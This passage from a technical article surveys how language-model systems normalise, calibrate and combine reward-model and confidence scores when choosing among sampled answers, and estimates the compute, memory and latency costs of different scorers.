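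Developers can instead add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] + λ · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²]

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores. The second, weighted by λ, is smallest when the scores are equally far above and below zero. Scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 16λ, while scores of 1 and −1, which have the same gap, incur none. Zero therefore marks the midpoint between the scores of the two answers being compared. Even if both answers are correct, training pushes one of them below zero, so a threshold at zero would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

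The absolute level of a reward model's score is meaningful only if training includes information about single answers. Some developers train a reward model with an explicit cut-off for acceptable answers, which makes it suitable for rules for when to stop sampling. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of good, normal or bad to the preference pairs, and training pushes each answer's probability into the matching part of a fixed rating scale. The labels raised accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks only slightly, from 64.6% to 64.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 67.6% to 68.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Small gains are expected because these benchmarks mostly test the order of answers, while the labels mostly concern their level.

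*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10. It converts a rating v into p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v, then rewards the verifier with log p̂ if the answer is right and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true chance of being right, so an answer that is right 70% of the time should get a rating of 7.5. Keeping p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents extreme logarithms. But because p̂ cannot exceed 0.9, a verifier that maximised this reward would give a 10 to every answer with at least a 90% chance of being right, and Best-of-N could not choose among those answers.

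### Rescaling the candidates for one prompt

Standardising needs neither references nor labels. It subtracts the mean m of the candidates' scores and divides by their standard deviation d:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − m) / d

Standardising the scores in the opening example gives 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 whatever constant we add first, and X wins. It also removes differences in units, but it inflates trivial differences. Scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values we get from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

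Adding up each answer's standardised scores is also a poor way to vote. The scores sum to zero across all candidates, so if the candidates give only two different answers, one total is the negative of the other. The answer with the higher average score then wins, however few candidates gave it. Applying a softmax after standardising avoids this problem because it makes every weight positive.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination for a confidence score. Its method generates 16 partial solutions in parallel, 128 tokens at a time, and occasionally copies the promising ones and drops others. Each step multiplies a partial solution's raw weight by exp(−H), where H is its recent token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. These weights can differ so much that copies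 of one partial solution take over the whole set. For example, if three partial solutions had entropies of 2, 12 and 14, the first would get more than 99.99% of the weight. Standardising would reduce its share to 80%, and even among 16 partial solutions no single one could get much more than that.

Giannone and colleagues point out that process reward scores did not need standardising because they usually lie between 0 and 1 already. Here the confidence score needed normalising, whereas the usual complaint is about reward scores. (The printed formula for the standardised weights omits the minus sign, but the surrounding text makes clear that low entropy should get more weight.) On the hardest quarter of problems from three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised single-answer accuracy by an average of 6.1 percentage points over independent sampling, though that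 comparison does not isolate the effect of standardising.

### Softmax weights and their temperature

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their softmax-weighted vote Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC). In their example, a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If each correct sample had twice the weight of each wrong one, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

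The softmax temperature T must suit the score's units. At T = 1, a difference of 0.05 in P(True) changes a candidate's weight by only 5%, so the result is close to a plain majority vote. When the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, a difference of 10 changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000, so the top candidate almost always determines the result. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore tuned T separately for each model and form of confidence, using a held-out tenth of the questions. The savings in responses reported earlier were obtained with these tuned temperatures. The table compares them with the savings from raw scores and from T = 1, again with 10 responses per question.

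| Form of confidence | Raw scores as weights | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, tuned T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| Average token probability | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| Stated number from 0 to 100 | 20% | −1% | 30% |

Normalising with an untuned temperature was worse than not normalising. With 30 responses and confidence stated as a number, T = 1 reduced accuracy by 2.6% relative to a plain vote. Two earlier studies had found little benefit in weighting votes by the model's confidence because the scores were too similar. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that a tuned softmax recovers the signal in those small differences. CISC needs some questions with known answers to tune the temperature.

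A tuned temperature works better than either extreme. At one extreme, choosing the single candidate with the highest P(True) out of 10 was only as accurate as a plain vote among 5.4 responses. At the other, using confidence only to break ties saved 28% of responses, compared with 46% for the tuned weights.

### Borda voting

Kang and colleagues avoid units altogether by ranking the candidates on self-certainty. The candidate at rank r then casts the following number of votes for its final answer:

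v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

This is a form of Borda voting, a method for combining ranked preferences. With p = 1, the two candidates for X in the opening example contribute 3 and 2 votes and the candidate for Y contributes 1, regardless of the scores' zero point or units. Setting p to 0 gives a majority vote, and a very large p gives Best-of-N. But the method discards the size of the gaps between scores, so a candidate contributes the same number of votes whether it leads the next one by 0.01 or by 10.

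Kang and colleagues compared ways of combining self-certainty with votes on the MATH test set, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Rule | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Highest total self-certainty per answer | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Borda, p = 0.5 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Borda, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |

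Averaging the scores for each answer does badly because it ignores how many candidates gave that answer. A common answer's average stays close to the typical score. A larger pool contains more wrong answers that appear only once, and one of them is likely to score higher than that average. With 64 candidates, averaging did much worse than taking the first usable answer, which was right 49.1% of the time.

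Summing did nearly as well as Borda voting in this test. Self-certainty is never negative, so each extra sample that gives an answer adds to that answer's total. Kang and colleagues object that sums depend on how the scores are scaled, but the table covers only one scaling. The cross-entropy version of self-certainty is higher by a constant, which would bring the summed result closer to a plain majority vote and leave the Borda result unchanged.

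Borda voting also has a parameter to tune, p. The best p rose from 0.5 with 8 candidates to 1.2 with 64. With 64 candidates, a p of 2 gave 60.0% accuracy, below the majority vote. Even the best setting stays close to an ordinary vote. At p = 1.2, the top-ranked of 64 candidates casts 3.4% of all votes, compared with 1.6% if all votes were equal.

### Quantiles, and what a rescaled score cannot show

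A quantile replaces a candidate's score with the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Like a rank, it survives any change that keeps the order, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If ties are rare, the quantile of a fresh answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N answers has a quantile below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its expected quantile is therefore

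E[best of N] = N / (N + 1)

The best of N candidates has an expected quantile of N / (N + 1) among the model's answers to the same prompt. This is 0.5 for one candidate, 0.8 for four, 0.89 for eight and 0.985 for 64. An extra candidate adds 1 / ((N + 1)(N + 2)) on average, so developers can calculate the diminishing returns in advance. But these numbers are the same for every prompt. A system that stops at the first answer with a quantile above 0.9 needs ten draws on average, regardless of how often the model answers that question correctly. Estimating the quantile accurately also takes many samples for each prompt.

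All methods that rescale scores within a prompt have this limitation. Suppose a well-calibrated verifier scores three candidate answers to an easy question and three to a hard one.

| Method | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Standardised | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Softmax, T = 0.05 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
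| Borda votes, p = 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Share of the three scoring lower | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

The easy question's scores equal the hard question's scores plus 0.8, so any method that uses only one prompt's scores and ignores an added constant must treat the two questions alike. Such a method removes the arbitrary constant, but also any sign that all the candidates are bad. This loses little information for a Bradley–Terry score, because its level means little, but for P(True) or a verifier's probability it can remove the information needed to apply a threshold.

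### Calibration curves fitted to labelled answers

Developers can keep the level by fitting a curve that converts a score s into a probability of being right. This requires answers that someone has already marked. A simple version is

P(right) = σ(a · s + b)

with a and b chosen to fit the marks. Temperature scaling adjusts only a. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, and histogram binning replaces all the scores in a bin with that bin's accuracy. A steadily rising curve leaves every ranking unchanged, while isotonic regression and binning can create ties.

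A single curve that converts scores to probabilities cannot correct for a zero point that shifts from prompt to prompt. In the earlier two-prompt example, the wrong answer to prompt A scored 1 and the right answer to prompt B scored −2, so every rising curve gives the wrong answer the higher probability.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found a similar limit in process reward models. They took partial solutions, had the answering model finish each one several times, and compared the share of correct endings with the reward model's score. The scores were too high, especially for weak answering models and hard questions. A process reward model's input doesn't identify which model will finish the solution, so the same score cannot be accurate for both a strong and a weak model. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and binning helped when scores were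 consistently too high, but typically failed on AIME problems, which are harder than the MATH questions used for fitting.

Park and colleagues instead replaced the reward model's final layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The new layer takes the network's internal state as input, so its correction can differ between questions. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to AIME problems, the expected calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

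*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) fits all the quantiles together using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another as efficiently as possible. This guarantees that a higher quantile never gets a lower value, whereas predicting each quantile separately does not. For the same reward model, answering model and competition, the paper reports an error of 0.77 before correction and 0.42 after it, compared with 0.43 for its adaptation of the earlier method. The two papers differ widely even on the uncorrected error. Both found that calibration helps, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fix a reward model that ranks badly and is sensitive to differences between the fitting questions and the test questions.

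Both groups use the corrected probabilities to decide how many candidates to draw, then pick among them by the original score, because Best-of-N depends only on how the candidates rank.

### Votes that count against an answer

Labels can also show which scores should count against an answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for a candidate with score s, assuming that candidates are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely:

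w = log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here q is the chance that the answering model gets this question right, and m is the number of different answers in the pool. The first term is positive if the score is more typical of right candidates than of wrong ones. The second term depends on the difficulty of the question. With five different answers, it is 1.79 when q is 0.6 and −0.81 when q is 0.1. When q is 0.1, each wrong answer is more common than the right one, so a candidate with an uninformative score counts against its own answer. Rescaling scores within a prompt removes the evidence they contain about q.

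In practice, Kuang and colleagues use simpler weights, such as

w = logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

and choose the cut-off b from labelled questions. A candidate that scores below b subtracts from its answer's total. The negative votes in the previous section came from an arbitrary shift of the scores, but here the labels determine where zero lies. Kuang and colleagues tested 35 pairings of answering models and process reward models. On average, the fitted weights beat a vote weighted by raw reward scores while using about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on a 500-question subset. The best weights differed greatly between pairings, so a developer who changes either model should fit them again.

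Negative weights also address a weakness of voting. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can be far from optimal in the worst case even when the reward is exact, and that drawing more samples need not help. Suppose a right answer with a reward of 1 appears in 10% of samples, and a wrong answer with a reward of 0.5 appears in 50%. The wrong answer gets 2.5 times as much total weight on average, so drawing more samples makes it more likely to win. Subtracting a cut-off of 0.75 from each reward makes the wrong answer's total negative, so the right answer wins. Best-of-N would also choose the right answer here, because it ignores how often an answer appears.

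### Combining scorers with different scales

A system with several scorers can turn each score into a yes-or-no verdict and then weight the verdicts by reliability. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for voters that make independent errors. A voter that is right with probability p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for a voter that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so one 90% voter narrowly outweighs five 60% voters.

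When a scorer gives yes-or-no verdicts and rejects every candidate, all answers tie with a total of zero. *Trust, But Verify* (2025), in which a model judges its own solutions, avoids this by multiplying each answer's number of votes by a smoothed average verdict. The smoothing starts from an assumed average of 0.5, so the most common answer still wins if the model rejects every candidate.

The 33 scorers that Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined produced unbounded scores, yes-or-no verdicts and ratings. Even with scores rescaled to a common range from 0 to 1, a plain average of ten leading reward models chose the right answer 69.1% of the time, less often than either the majority vote or the single top-ranked reward model. The scorers differed too much in quality for a plain average to work well, with success rates up to 37.5 percentage points apart. Weights fitted to a large labelled set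 improved on the plain average by as much as 11.2 points, but accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average when only 1% of the labels were available.

Weaver estimates each scorer's reliability mainly from how often the scorers agree. It converts the scores to yes-or-no verdicts, discards the weakest scorers and assumes that the rest make independent errors. Suppose three such scorers are each equally reliable on right and wrong candidates, and all are better than chance. If the first agrees with the second on 74% of candidates and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, and no labelled answers are needed to work this out. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem, using a few labelled questions to estimate how often candidates are right, and then computes each candidate's probability of being correct.

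Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that converting scores to verdicts led to better selection than the other calibration methods they tried, even though it discards a lot of detail. With dozens of verdicts per candidate, the combined probability can still take many values, so ties are less of a problem than with a single scorer. The assumption that scorers make independent errors is more doubtful, since gains shrank as scorers were added. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this partly to biases the scorers share on hard questions.

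## What scoring costs in time, memory and access

Weaver can use 33 scorers, so a system that draws 100 candidates may have to run 3,300 scoring passes to answer one question, compared with 100 for a single reward model. How much of a burden these passes are depends on how much of the computation the answering model has already done.

### What each scorer computes

A language model first processes all the prompt's tokens together. At every layer, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called the key and the value, in a cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the model uses all its weights and reads the cache instead of processing the earlier tokens again.

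A reward model has its own weights and would compute different keys and values, so it cannot use the generator's cache. It has to process the whole prompt and candidate from the beginning.

P(True) uses the cache, so the generator only has to process the short yes-or-no question about its answer. If the server has already deleted the cache, the generator must also process the prompt and answer again, and P(True) takes as much arithmetic as a reward model of the same size.

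Self-certainty needs no further pass, though it does need the whole distribution at every position. The generator first produces a raw number, or logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. If zⱼ is the logit of token j, the earlier formula becomes, at one position,

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/V) Σⱼ zⱼ − log V

The generator already computes the first term to get its probabilities, so the only new work is averaging the logits. A server can add each position's value to a running total and discard the logits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, storing the logits for later would take 256 MB for a 1,000-token candidate and 16 GB for 64 such candidates.

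### A worked example

A model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with P parameters needs roughly 2P operations per token. Suppose a generator and a reward model each have 8 billion parameters, the prompt has 200 tokens and each candidate answer has 1,000.

| Task | Tokens processed | Operations | Compared with generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate one candidate | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 100% |
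| Score it with the reward model | 1,200 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 120% |
| Compute P(True) | about 10 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1% |

The first row leaves out the prompt because the generator processes it once for all the candidates. If the reward model's server also caches the shared prompt, scoring falls to about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per candidate. With or without this caching, the reward model roughly doubles the number of operations.

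The 2P rule omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention takes 4d · T(T + 1)/2 operations per layer for reading T tokens, where d is the size of the model's internal state. For a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, attention adds 2% to the computation needed to read 1,200 tokens and 26% to that needed to read 16,000.

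At 16 bits per parameter, the reward model's weights take up 16 GB of GPU memory, even when the model is idle. That space could otherwise hold the caches of about 100 more candidates, since Llama-3.1-8B uses about 131 kB of cache per token, or 157 MB for this prompt and candidate.

### Why reading is faster than writing

Doubling the arithmetic doesn't necessarily double the waiting time. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. When the model reads a text, the GPU fetches the weights once for all the tokens.

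Suppose a GPU can fetch 3 terabytes and perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly like an Nvidia H100. Fetching 16 GB of weights takes 5.3 milliseconds, so generating 1,000 tokens takes at least 5.3 seconds. The reward model processes its 1,200 tokens in about 0.04 seconds.

Batching narrows this gap. When the generator writes several candidates at once, it produces one token for each of them every time it reads its weights from memory, while the reward model's work grows with every candidate.

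| Candidates written together | Time to write | Time to score | Scoring compared with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 s | 0.04 s | 0.7% |
| 16 | 5.3 s | 0.6 s | 12% |
| 170 | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 120% |

With about 170 candidates, arithmetic takes as long as fetching the model's weights from memory, and the time spent on scoring approaches what the operation count implies. These figures ignore the time to fetch the caches, which slows generation in large batches. A reward model therefore adds little delay for one user on a quiet machine, but it could halve the number of questions a fully loaded server can answer.

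### Measured times

Montgomery and colleagues timed the generation and scoring of solutions on a single H100 GPU using vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. The generator had 32 billion parameters and wrote solutions of up to 16,000 tokens to problems from the 2025 AIME competition. One verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and read each solution without its reasoning. The other, Heimdall, was trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator and wrote two long critiques of every solution.

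| Solutions | Generate | Score with the 1.5B verifier | Score with Heimdall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.21 s | 657 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 6.65 s | 13,161 s |

Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier took 2.0% as much arithmetic as generating them, but only 0.1% as much time. Writing four solutions took barely longer than writing one, as we would expect when the model's weights are fetched from memory once for all four. Heimdall took more than twice as long as generation because it wrote its critiques token by token. P(True) would lose its speed advantage in the same way if the model reasoned at length about its own answers before judging them.

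The verifier was fast partly because it was small. If scoring time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 32-billion-parameter verifier would need about 35 seconds to score 32 solutions, still only 2.5% of the time taken to generate them. Memory would be the harder problem, because each 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB for its weights and an H100 typically has 80 GB. When the small verifier alone chose the best of 32 solutions (Best-of-N), it got 60.8% of the AIME problems right, against 66.6% for a majority vote. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores raised accuracy to 68.8% and took no more compute than Best-of-N.

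Scoring takes longer relative to generating when answers are shorter and generators are smaller. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates the GPU time for its experiments on two Nvidia L40S cards. Generating 92,160 maths solutions took 48 to 60 GPU-hours, and scoring them with the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang and colleagues took 4 to 6, or about 7% to 13% as long. For programming, a 3-billion-parameter model generated 168,448 answers of about 750 tokens in 26 to 40 GPU-hours. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 42,496 programs, 32 at a time, in 2 to 3 GPU-hours. Per program, scoring took between 20% and 46% as long as generating. The ranges are wide because the experimenters did not log each stage's exact time.

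The scorer's size matters just as much. By the 2P rule, a scorer with 400 million parameters would add only about 0.6% to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter generator, if both process the same number of tokens. Weaver's ensemble needs far more computation and memory, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues use reward models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model alone take up 144 GB.

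### Scorers that use the generator's hidden states

A reward model repeats work because it starts from the text. The generator has already turned that text into hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, train a linear scorer called SWIFT on these states. For each token t, it computes two weighted sums of the hidden states from all layers. One gives a reward rₜ, and the other, after a sigmoid, gives a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The candidate's score is the weighted average

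R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ

For Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states at one token contain 33 × 4,096 numbers, counting the embedding layer. With two weights per number, there are about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as in the reward models in the comparison. Scoring a 1,000-token candidate takes roughly 5 × 10⁸ operations, about 35,000 times fewer than the reward model needs in the worked example. Storing the candidate's hidden states would take 270 MB at 16 bits, but this isn't necessary because the formula needs only two running totals.

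Guo, Yang and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per data set, with eight answers to each question, all marked right or wrong. They compared it with six public reward models and with a version of one of them, Eurus-7B, that they had fine-tuned on the same questions and answers. The table gives Best-of-N accuracy on 500 test questions, averaged over three generators and pools of 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

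| Data set | Best public reward model | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

The comparison with the public models favours SWIFT because SWIFT was trained on each generator's own answers to the same kind of question. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT leads it by only 0.6 points on GSM8K. Using four layers instead of all 33 lowered SWIFT's average accuracy on the three maths data sets from 74.6% to 74.5%. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, SWIFT was orders of magnitude faster than the reward models.

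Guo, Yang and colleagues also combined SWIFT with each reward model in two ways. One method rescaled both sets of scores from 0 to 1 within each pool and averaged them. The other ranked the candidates by each score and picked the one whose worse rank was best. Accuracy rose on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but showed no significant gain on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead. Combining the scores can therefore improve selection, but it saves no computation because the system still has to run the reward model.

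Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a small transformer with about 2 million parameters on hidden states and compare it with the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang and colleagues. The small model uses only the final layer's state at the end of each reasoning step, so it processes far fewer positions than there are tokens. Li and Zhu estimate that it needs about five orders of magnitude fewer operations per candidate than the large model. With eight candidates per question, it nearly matched the large model on GSM8K, but the large model did better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

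Li and Zhu's ablation shows that such a small scorer can work because the generator has already extracted the useful information. On GSM8K, with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, the hidden-state scorer reached 86.3% accuracy. A similarly small scorer trained from scratch on the text reached 82.2%, and was close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones for the same question. Adding text to the hidden states did not help.

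These scorers share features with both options that Huang and colleagues compare. They learn from answers marked right or wrong, as reward models do, but they use what the answering model has already computed, as confidence scores do, so they do not need a second large model.

### Waiting time on a busy server

The time to draw and score a batch also depends on what else the server is doing. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that other requests can slow the generation of every token and make new requests wait. A larger batch can also take longer, partly because it isn't finished until its longest answer is complete.

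Their method draws candidates in at most two batches. After the first, it notes the best reward and how long generation and scoring took. A slow first batch suggests that a second would also be slow. The method converts the best reward to its quantile u among the model's answers to that prompt. If it then draws N more candidates, the expected improvement in the quantile is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

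For u = 0.9 and N = 10, this is 0.038. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 for each candidate and 0.005 for each second of waiting, in the same units. If the second batch is expected to take 2 seconds, its total penalty is 0.02 and it is worth drawing. If it is expected to take 10 seconds, the penalty is 0.06 and the system should stop. In practice the quantile is unknown, so the method estimates it from the first batch and from data on other prompts.

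Jacobson and colleagues tested the method on stored rewards from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They converted waiting time into an equivalent number of candidates at a fixed rate and added it to the candidate count. They then measured how much the method reduced this total while matching the average quantile of Best-of-40.

| How waiting time depends on batch size | One second costs as much as 10 candidates | One second costs as much as 100 candidates |
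|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% saved | 0.0% saved |
| Half of it grows in proportion | 2.6% saved | 2.6% saved |
| All of it grows in proportion | 14.0% saved | 28.2% saved |

The waiting times were simulated, not measured on a server. The simulation made them highly variable and assumed that the first batch's time predicts the second's perfectly, which favours the method. The 28.2% saving also requires a server so full that it has to process candidates in turn. When a server can process them all in parallel, tracking elapsed time brings almost no benefit.

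### What it costs to train confidence

P(True) takes little compute, but Huang and colleagues use it after extra training, which takes additional compute. They took 2,000 questions from each of nine data sets and had the model answer each one 32 times, for up to 576,000 responses. The training target for each response combined P(True) with how often other samples agreed, so nobody had to mark answers. They then trained the model for one pass through 100,000 examples using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

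We can compare this with the compute needed to run a reward model, using the sizes in the worked example. Generating 576,000 responses of 1,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training on 100,000 of them takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ more, if a training step takes three times as many operations as reading. Scoring a candidate with P(True) instead of the reward model then saves 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, so the savings equal the operations spent on generation and training after about 790,000 candidates, or 49,000 questions with 16 candidates each. Huang and colleagues' responses were probably shorter, which would reduce the compute needed for training.

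That number is small for a popular service but large for a single research project. The calculation also assumes that a suitable reward model already exists. Developers can use a public reward model with many generators, but they have to repeat confidence training for each generator. They also have to train SWIFT separately for each generator, because hidden states mean different things in different models.

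### Access to token probabilities

Confidence also needs information that the operator of a model may not provide.

| Score | What the developer needs from the generator |
|---|---|
| Reward model, agreement, confidence stated in words | text |
| Average log-probability | probability of each sampled token |
| P(True) | probability of "Yes" as the next token |
| Negative entropy | full distribution, or the likeliest tokens as an approximation |
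| Self-certainty | full distribution |
| SWIFT and HSRM | hidden states |

A reward model has an advantage in access because it can score answers from any model that returns text. Developers who run an open model themselves can get everything in the table if their serving software exposes it, but those who use a commercial interface can get only what the provider returns. Guo, Yang and colleagues name GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as closed models that give access to logits, but the OpenAI documentation they cite is from 2023 and doesn't show what current models return. They also trained a version of SWIFT on logits alone, which averaged 52.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 57.5% for the version trained on hidden states. That test used open models, so it shows how much information logits contain but not whether a commercial interface provides enough of them.

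Some measures need only the most likely tokens at each position. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, compute entropy from the top ten, because these usually hold most of the probability. Their score depends on where in the answer the model is uncertain, and they prefer answers where the uncertainty comes early. The score needs one entropy value per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 4 kB of storage. Ten tokens would not be enough for self-certainty, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, because they would supply only ten of its 128,000 terms.

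If an interface returns only text, a developer can estimate P(True) by asking the model many times whether an answer is true and taking the fraction of "True" replies. If P(True) is 0.8, 100 repetitions give a standard error of 0.04. That is too noisy to separate candidates whose P(True) differs by 0.05, and 100 calls per candidate are no longer a negligible expense.

There is little public information about how commercial systems choose among parallel samples. Zhao and colleagues give Grok Heavy and Gemini Deep Think as examples of systems that sample several responses and select the best. Their description doesn't specify whether these systems use a reward model, a vote, the model's own confidence or some combination, so the products are not evidence for either reward models or confidence.

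### When the reward model's cost matters

For a reward model that only reads, the 2P rule gives a quick estimate of the extra arithmetic:

scoring / generating ≈ (reward model's parameters / generator's parameters) × (tokens read / tokens written)

The ratio is small when a small scorer checks long solutions, as in the tests by Montgomery and colleagues. The reward model's memory use matters less if the model is already running for another purpose, such as filtering unsafe answers, and is also suitable for ranking candidates. Even a large scorer may add little delay if it has its own GPU, because it can score answers that finish early while the generator writes the rest.

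Long prompts with short answers are the worst case for a reward model. Suppose a user asks a question about a 20,000-token document, and an 8-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers of 100 tokens each. On the GPU from the earlier example, reading the document takes 0.64 seconds and writing all the answers takes 0.53 seconds. An equal-sized reward model that rereads the document for each answer needs about 10 seconds. If it caches the document, it needs about 0.7 seconds, which is more than half the time the generator took. P(True) requires processing about 160 extra tokens for all 16 answers, which would take less than 0.01 seconds in a single batch.

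## Head-to-head tests of selection accuracy

P(True) needs about 1% as much arithmetic as generating an answer, so it could replace a reward model with little added computation if it picked correct answers as often. Huang and colleagues compared the two directly on models trained with their Self-Calibration method.

### How Self-Calibration trains P(True)

The training target for each answer z is its share of the model's 32 responses to the question, weighted by P(True):

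target(z) = (sum of cᵢ over responses that end in z) / (sum of cᵢ over all responses)

Here cᵢ is P(True) for response i. Suppose three responses end in 42 and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while a fourth ends in 7 and scores 0.6. The target is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 for 42 and 0.2 for 7. After training, one short pass should roughly match the number that would otherwise require 32 responses.

To get varied responses, Huang and colleagues adjust the sampling temperature at every token. With their settings, it is 0.09 when the next-token entropy is 0.1 and 0.64 when the entropy is 1, so the model explores more where it is less certain. (The paper's text describes the reverse, but its formula gives these values.)

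The training loss has two parts:

Loss = Σ SmoothL1(P(True), target) + 0.1 · Σ −log p(y | x)

The first part moves P(True) towards the target. The second trains the model to write responses whose target is above 0.75, so that learning to judge answers doesn't damage its ability to produce them.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the smooth L1 loss with the full squared error, single-answer accuracy on a counting test fell from 65.9% to 56.5%. Smooth L1 is half the squared error for errors below a changeover point, usually 1, and linear above it. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with that setting the replacement only doubles this part of the loss relative to the other part. Either the method is sensitive to that balance or training runs vary a lot by chance.

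A wrong answer can get the highest target if most responses share it. Suppose 11 of 16 responses end in the same wrong answer, the other five are right, and all 16 have the same P(True). The wrong answer's target is then about 0.69. The right answer would get a higher target only if its responses had more than 2.2 times the P(True) of the wrong ones. If 25 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, again with equal P(True), its target is 0.78, which passes the 0.75 cut-off, so the second part of the loss trains the model to write the wrong solutions.

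### Better calibration, with little effect on votes

Calibration error fell for all three models on all six data sets. AUROC, which measures ranking across all questions, rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and data set and fell in the other five. The table shows both measures for two of the models.

| Model | Data set | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
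| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.137 → 0.038 | 0.724 → 0.754 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 0.126 → 0.086 | 0.852 → 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object Counting | 0.279 → 0.097 | 0.538 → 0.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.070 → 0.060 | 0.807 → 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.874 → 0.169 | 0.686 → 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 0.624 → 0.189 | 0.725 → 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object Counting | 0.724 → 0.058 | 0.681 → 0.810 |
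| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.552 → 0.101 | 0.642 → 0.783 |

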